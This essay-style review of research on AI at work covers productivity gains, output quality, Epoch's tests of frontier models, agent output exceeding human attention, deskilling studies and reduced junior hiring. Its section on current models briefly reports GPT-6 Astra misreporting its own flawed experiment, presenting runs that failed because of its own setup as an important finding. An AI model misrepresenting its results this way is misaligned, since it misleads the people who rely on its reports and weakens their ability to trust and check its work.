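The gains tend to shrink as researchers measure something closer to the final product. By the second quarter of 2026, for example, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the website The State of AI. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code. When the company polled 130 of its research staff, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

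METR looked at the intended result of all this work, better AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

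The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The three figures are eight times the code, four times the output by the staff's own estimate, and perhaps twice the progress. They have different baselines, so we can't simply divide one by another, but they fit the pattern one would expect if other parts of the job limit the benefit of faster coding.

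Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found something similar in a randomised trial with social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. The company gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, starting in March 2026. After six months, those 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

Six months is a short time in social science, where a paper can take years, so more papers may still come. The two groups also didn't differ much in how they worked. For example, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of being offered Claude Code, and the effect of using it could be much larger.

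Users are probably right that AI speeds up many of their routine tasks. The evidence is strongest for well-defined tasks and recent models. Users' estimates of how much faster they work are much less reliable, especially when the claimed gain is small, and a whole project often speeds up less than the individual tasks within it.

### Whether the work is good enough

When a professional checks the output, quality usually holds up. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, both AI tools improved the students' legal work, but o1-preview introduced some invented material. Students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. Vincent AI looks up sources first, which seems to have helped. Choi and Xie found that firms using AI kept ledgers with 12% more detail, which makes accounts more informative but not necessarily more correct. Physicians in the scribe trial occasionally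 found inaccuracies in the draft notes that could have mattered for a patient.

The developers in METR's early 2025 trial submitted code of similar quality with and without AI. Their projects had strict reviewers, so they had to fix the AI's mistakes before the code would be accepted. Those fixes presumably caused part of the slowdown.

Anthropic compared 192 of its engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the adopters added much more code, and that engineers later deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is encouraging, but the engineers chose when to adopt agents. Code can also remain because nobody has looked at it closely, which is more likely when there is far more of it.

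The social science study has a weaker result on quality. A language model used as a grader gave higher scores to work by researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They may have been better researchers to begin with, and a language model may prefer writing that another language model helped produce.

### How current models do on professional tasks

Even the best models of late 2026 fall short on demanding work when no professional corrects them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

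Epoch had introduced the test a month earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded each result against the requirements it would apply to a human's work, and a score of 100% meant it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

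The mistakes were often failures of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed too much information into its chart.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is quite close to what professional excellence requires, since the researchers can leave the charts to AI and plan the research themselves.

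Other assessments of current models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "professional outputs that match industry standards". This is a more generous verdict than Epoch's, but OpenAI sells the models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law and finance, though they rate it poorly at software engineering. The ranking doesn't show whether a law firm could use the model's work unchanged. Kan and colleagues also chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate.

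Whether imperfect output is useful depends largely on how long it takes to check. Suppose a report takes an hour to write. A person has AI draft it, checks the draft, and writes the report themselves if the draft is no good. If checking takes 20 minutes, AI saves time on average if more than a third of the drafts are usable. If checking takes 50 minutes, more than five in six must be usable.

Staff at Anthropic seem to follow this logic. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

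The users Claude interviewed in December 2025 didn't have access to any of the models Epoch tested, so some of their complaints about unreliability are probably out of date. AI's work is often good enough for routine tasks that a professional can check quickly. The evidence doesn't support handing whole professional tasks to AI without checking the results, and checking takes up some of the time that AI saves.

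### Where the saved time goes

Choi and Xie provide the most direct support for the last part of professional excellence. Accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time, or nearly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to higher-value tasks such as talking to clients and quality assurance. This is almost exactly the change users described, although the accountants who adopted AI may already have been moving in that direction.

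In other workplaces, people mostly seem to do more work. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more hours of the day, often without being asked. The French freelancer in Anthropic's interviews similarly complained of having to run faster to stay in place, but at this company much of the pressure came from the workers themselves.

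Some of the extra work is clearly worth doing. In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, people said they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, including extra testing, documentation and repairs to small, long-standing annoyances. They also said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. But Anthropic couldn't tell from its data whether the time saved went to more engineering, checking Claude's output or time away from work.

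AI may speed up one part of a scientist's job but leave more work waiting at the next. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. A scientist who enjoys coming up with ideas may be happy with a longer list, but might also spend the saved hours in the lab trying to catch up. The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, which has the same weaknesses as the developers' estimates.

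Employers often get the benefit first. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the business's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest.

These figures show who gained, but not how people used their time. A company's output can grow because its lawyers now spend more time on difficult cases. Employees may also hide their gains. One executive found that staff didn't want to say how much time AI was saving them, because they hoped to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. If employees elsewhere also hide the time they save, the 1% figure is too low.

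Time saved by one person can also become work for someone else. Huxiu describes what people at one company called "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team. The sender spends a few seconds, but the recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants. Researchers who asked only the sender about productivity would count this as a gain.

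### Output and attention at Anthropic

Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff use AI so heavily, but it has published the most detailed account of the effects of that use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase didn't come only from hiring better people. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

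People can't keep up with everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives estimates of how long a person would need just to read a week of their agents' output, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | about 180,000 |
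| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | about 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | about 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | about 6.4 million |

For non-technical employees as a whole, reading everything would take about half the working week. Much of it is presumably intermediate text that nobody needs to read, but a lawyer has to know which parts matter and can't always tell without reading them. The engineers can't read it all, because that would take more than the 168 hours in a week. They have to rely on samples, automated tests or other agents to check the work.

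Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for a human accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. A company has little reason to exhaust its staff just to keep software busy. Still, the figure shows that human attention now limits how much the agents can do.

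Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents, using one agent to check another's work, and writing instructions for groups of agents. The share of their interactive Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of this, but meetings increased by 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

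It's debatable whether this is the higher-value work users had in mind. Deciding what a team should build is strategic, and Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. One product design team stopped writing short pieces of website text once AI could do it, and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude, which is arguably a more skilled job.

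On the other hand, one engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Telling urgent requests from trivial ones takes attention, but it's hardly mastery of a profession. Hochstein connects this to an old idea from research on automation in safety-critical systems, that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it.

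The promise that freed time will go to more valuable work therefore has the weakest support. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study are the clearest example of people who do get that result. More often, people in the studies produce more, supervise more or wait for a slower stage of the project to catch up, and the studies rarely measure whether the new work is more valuable than the old. A better test would give AI to a random half of the people in a profession and have everyone keep a diary of their working hours for a year.

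## Whether handing over routine work costs professionals their skills or jobs

A lawyer in Israel told Claude that reviewing contracts with AI saves time, and then asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" AI has taken over a routine task for this lawyer, which is the first half of professional excellence, but the lawyer isn't sure the time saved is worth the skill they might be losing.

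Routine tasks also train people and give employers a reason to pay them. Junior lawyers learn to spot a dangerous clause by reading hundreds of harmless ones, and clients pay for many of those hours. If AI reads the contracts, senior lawyers may lose some of their skill, junior lawyers may never learn, and the firm may need fewer of both. Professionals who hand over routine work to master their profession could therefore make mastery harder to reach.

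### Fears about jobs

In the December interviews, 22.3% of people raised concerns about jobs and the economy, second only to unreliability. Anthropic found that this concern predicted a person's overall feeling about AI better than any other. Claude judged both the concern and the feeling from the same conversation, so someone who talked at length about layoffs would get a lower sentiment rating. But regions where more people raised this concern also tended to be less positive about AI. In North America, 24.6% raised it and about 35% were less than positive about AI. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the figures were 18.2% and 24%.

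Most people who discussed economic displacement were talking about the future. A classifier run on the full interviews found the subject in 18% of conversations, but only 4% of respondents had seen it happen. One was a technical support specialist in the United States whose company laid them off in May to replace them with an AI system.

More people (28%) talked about AI improving their finances, and 19% had already experienced this. Among entrepreneurs, small business owners and people with side projects, 47% reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of people employed by institutions. Gains and losses were most evenly split among freelance creatives, of whom 23% had benefited and 17% had more precarious work. Finishing routine tasks faster often raises a business owner's income, but not necessarily an employee's.

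### Who feels threatened

Anthropic's April 2026 analysis of the same interviews examined a narrower question: whether people thought AI was already replacing their own role or soon would. It compared the answers with observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude. The share of people who thought this rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure.

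Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, according to the news site TechInformed. The trend line therefore puts the share of programmers who mention the worry about 10 percentage points above the share in an occupation where nobody uses Claude. That difference is large relative to the least exposed jobs, where few people mentioned the worry. People in the top quarter for exposure mentioned it three times as often as people in the bottom quarter.

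Anthropic's main article, by contrast, says that worry about displacement is spread fairly evenly across types of job. The two findings are compatible if the main article also included worries about other people's work. A primary school teacher, for example, can fear mass unemployment without expecting to lose their own job.

The link between exposure and fear suggests that people have a reasonable idea of where AI is being used, but it doesn't show that they can predict who will lose a job. Programmers also read and talk about AI more than most people, which could make them more worried whatever their risk. Exposure could still rise a lot. People use Claude for 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while language models could in theory help with 94%, according to an outside estimate that Anthropic uses for comparison.

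The April analysis also compared people's fear with how much AI had changed their speed, on a scale where 1 is much slower, 4 is no change and 7 is much faster. The relationship was U-shaped. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to feel threatened, and among everyone else, fear grew steadily with the speedup.

The two ends of the U seem to reflect different problems. Some of the people AI slowed down were artists and writers who found it too rigid for their own work but still feared it would make paid work harder to find. AI can threaten an illustrator's income without being useful to the illustrator, as long as it is good enough for their clients.

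People like the accountant with the 15-minute financing task are at the other end. If the accountant does eight of these a week, 16 hours of work become two. The firm could use the other 14 hours to advise clients, which would be professional excellence, or it could have fewer accountants do the same work. The choice depends mostly on how much more advice clients want to buy, which the accountant has little control over.

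As far as Claude could infer people's career stage, early-career workers were much more likely than senior workers to feel threatened and less likely to say they benefited personally (60%, against 80%). Both gaps make sense if early-career workers do more of the routine work.

The June 2026 results of Anthropic's Economic Index Survey support this explanation. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and understanding context. Experienced people were especially likely to add building trust and managing others. This is a problem for junior workers, because people usually acquire these abilities by spending years on the simpler tasks.

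### Fears about skills, and what tests show

In the December interviews, 16.3% of respondents raised concerns about cognitive atrophy, Anthropic's term for losing skills or the habit of thinking by relying too much on AI. A classifier that searched the whole of each conversation found it in 17%, and nearly half of those people had seen it themselves. A larger share, a third of respondents, said AI helped them learn or would do so, and 30% had experienced this.

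Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have witnessed atrophy. Anthropic presumes that they saw it in their students, so this is weak evidence about whether teachers are losing their own skills. Students noticed it too, though less often than teachers (16% against 24%).

Tradespeople had a much better experience. Among them, 45% had learned something with AI and only 4% had seen atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and that students in institutions are more tempted to use it as a shortcut. Another possible reason is that tradespeople rarely give AI the core of their trade. An electrician who asks Claude about tax still does all the wiring, but a lawyer who has AI read contracts is handing over work that lawyers need to be good at.

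Interviews can't settle how much skill people lose by handing work to AI, because the loss doesn't show while they have its help. A lawyer's contract reviews may look as good as ever until she has to do one alone. To measure the loss, researchers need to test how well people do the work without AI.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

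This is worrying because the doctors were experts and the change took only months. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The AI was also an image-recognition system that marks suspicious spots on a screen. Even if relying on it makes doctors worse at finding those spots themselves, that is weak evidence about how using a chatbot affects a lawyer's skills.

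In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment that Anthropic published, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who used an AI assistant learned less than those who didn't. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, completed a task with a software library they didn't know, with or without the assistant, and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

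Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But they chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have done better anyway. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare after a year on the job.

These two studies measure different kinds of harm, and the second seems more serious for professional excellence. Some lost skills don't matter much. Few clients care whether their accountant can still add up a ledger by hand. A senior programmer who hands over a familiar task can probably relearn it, but for a junior programmer, the same task may be the only chance to learn how the software works. So whether a task is routine enough to hand over depends on whether the person has already mastered it.

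Skill loss also makes AI's mistakes harder to catch, because a lawyer who can't read a contract unaided can't reliably check AI's reading of it. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers in Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff worried about losing skills, working less with one another and eventually losing their jobs.

### Why the heaviest delegators are optimistic

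The Economic Index Survey by Anthropic found that people whose use of Claude was more automated were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. They were more optimistic about all six aspects covered, especially pay and the ability to find a new job. The other four were job security, meaning, autonomy and human contact. If delegation ruined skills and careers, one would expect the people who delegate most to be the most pessimistic.

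Across all respondents, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and heavy delegators were more likely to say so. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and this view was about equally common however much people delegated. That is somewhat reassuring, since people who hand over whole tasks might be expected to learn less.

One explanation is selection, because people who are enthusiastic about AI are probably more willing to hand it entire tasks. Anthropic checked this by controlling for how long people had been using Claude.ai, and the results barely changed. But length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Someone can sign up early because their job requires it, or sign up late and become enthusiastic within a week.

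A person's position at work may matter more. Nearly a quarter of the respondents were managers, and delegation is much less risky for someone who decides what to do with the time saved. Causation could also run the other way, since people who feel secure in their careers may be less afraid to let AI do their work.

The answers about skills are self-assessments, and Anthropic concedes that they don't rule out skill erosion. A skill can become more valuable while the person gets worse at it. For example, a programmer may earn more for directing AI agents while forgetting how to fix a difficult bug alone. Programmers in METR's early 2025 experiment were wrong about whether AI had made them faster, and it is surely harder to judge whether one's own understanding has deepened.

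The optimism may be compatible with the April finding that people with the largest speedups felt most threatened, because the April analysis measured whether people mentioned a threat to their role, while the June analysis measured whether they expected AI to have a positive effect. Someone could expect a raise this year and still think the job might disappear. An operations manager in Anthropic's November 2026 study of companies that use Claude seems to have felt some of this tension. According to Huxiu, she woke at 3 a.m. worrying about her prospects and asked Claude how to stand out so that AI couldn't do all of her work.

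People were much more pessimistic about their junior colleagues than about themselves. Only 10% of the June respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as the reason, or about 4% of all respondents. Over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job at more than 60%.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since an experienced person's job can be safe when a junior's isn't. But if the forecasts about juniors were right, and each respondent had a different colleague in mind, at least a fifth of those colleagues would lose their jobs within a year. People may find it easier to imagine misfortune happening to someone else.

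### Fewer openings for juniors

So far, AI seems to have affected juniors mainly by keeping them from getting hired. The best evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The most exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

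Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. The shortfall came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than laying them off, and pay hardly changed. This fits quite well with the June respondents' sense that juniors are the most vulnerable, but poorly with their prediction that junior colleagues would lose their jobs.

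The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Professional excellence involves both kinds of use. In a law firm, for example, the same AI system could replace part of a junior lawyer's job and make a senior partner more productive.

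Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT came out, particularly around the pandemic. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computer jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

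Other research supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. TechInformed describes an earlier Anthropic study that used a US government survey and found no clear effect on unemployment. The study did find a 14% fall in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into occupations exposed to AI, but this was barely statistically significant. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the US and the UK beginning in 2022. ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022, so something else probably caused at least part of the decline.

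In Anthropic's study of 58 companies, two-thirds said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who had resigned.

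One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could query the database themselves with AI. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. The executives got their answers faster, but the company no longer had a way to train new people to tell them when an answer was wrong.

All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose them for variety, so the two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for the whole economy. The companies may also find AI a more flattering explanation for a hiring freeze than weak sales.

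At Anthropic itself, juniors' share of technical hires also fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In April 2026, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. But the company has roughly tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, it would now employ twice as many juniors as before, despite their smaller share.

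A company that grows this fast may also want people who need little training, whether or not it uses AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers question the study's motives and framing, as Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. Investors might well welcome the claim that Anthropic's product can replace entry-level staff.

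The evidence from the traditional professions is more mixed. ICAEW's *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026) acknowledges reports that all the Big Four accountancy firms had cut junior hiring over two years. But each still planned to take on at least 1,000 juniors this year. ICAEW is a professional body that trains accountants, so it has an interest in firms hiring juniors, though the hiring plans come from the firms themselves.

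*AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* (Taddia, 2026) reports that about seven in ten law firm leaders expect the role of junior lawyers to change significantly. Entry-level jobs may also be getting harder to get. The consultancy PwC analyzed over a billion job postings and found that junior roles in occupations exposed to AI increasingly require skills once expected in senior roles (Fortune, 2026). Applicants would then need experience that they used to gain in those junior jobs.

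Each employer has a reason to let other firms train juniors. Training a junior costs money for years, and the junior can then leave for a competitor, so a firm with good AI may prefer to hire experienced people. If most firms do this, there will eventually be fewer experienced people to hire, and fewer who can check what AI produces.

Some law firms are trying to avoid this by having junior and senior lawyers review AI's first drafts together, Huxiu reports, so that the juniors can develop judgement without writing every draft themselves. This might work, since in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the programmers who asked for explanations learned more than those who just took the code, and a senior lawyer can explain why a clause is dangerous. But it takes senior lawyers' time, which AI was supposed to free.
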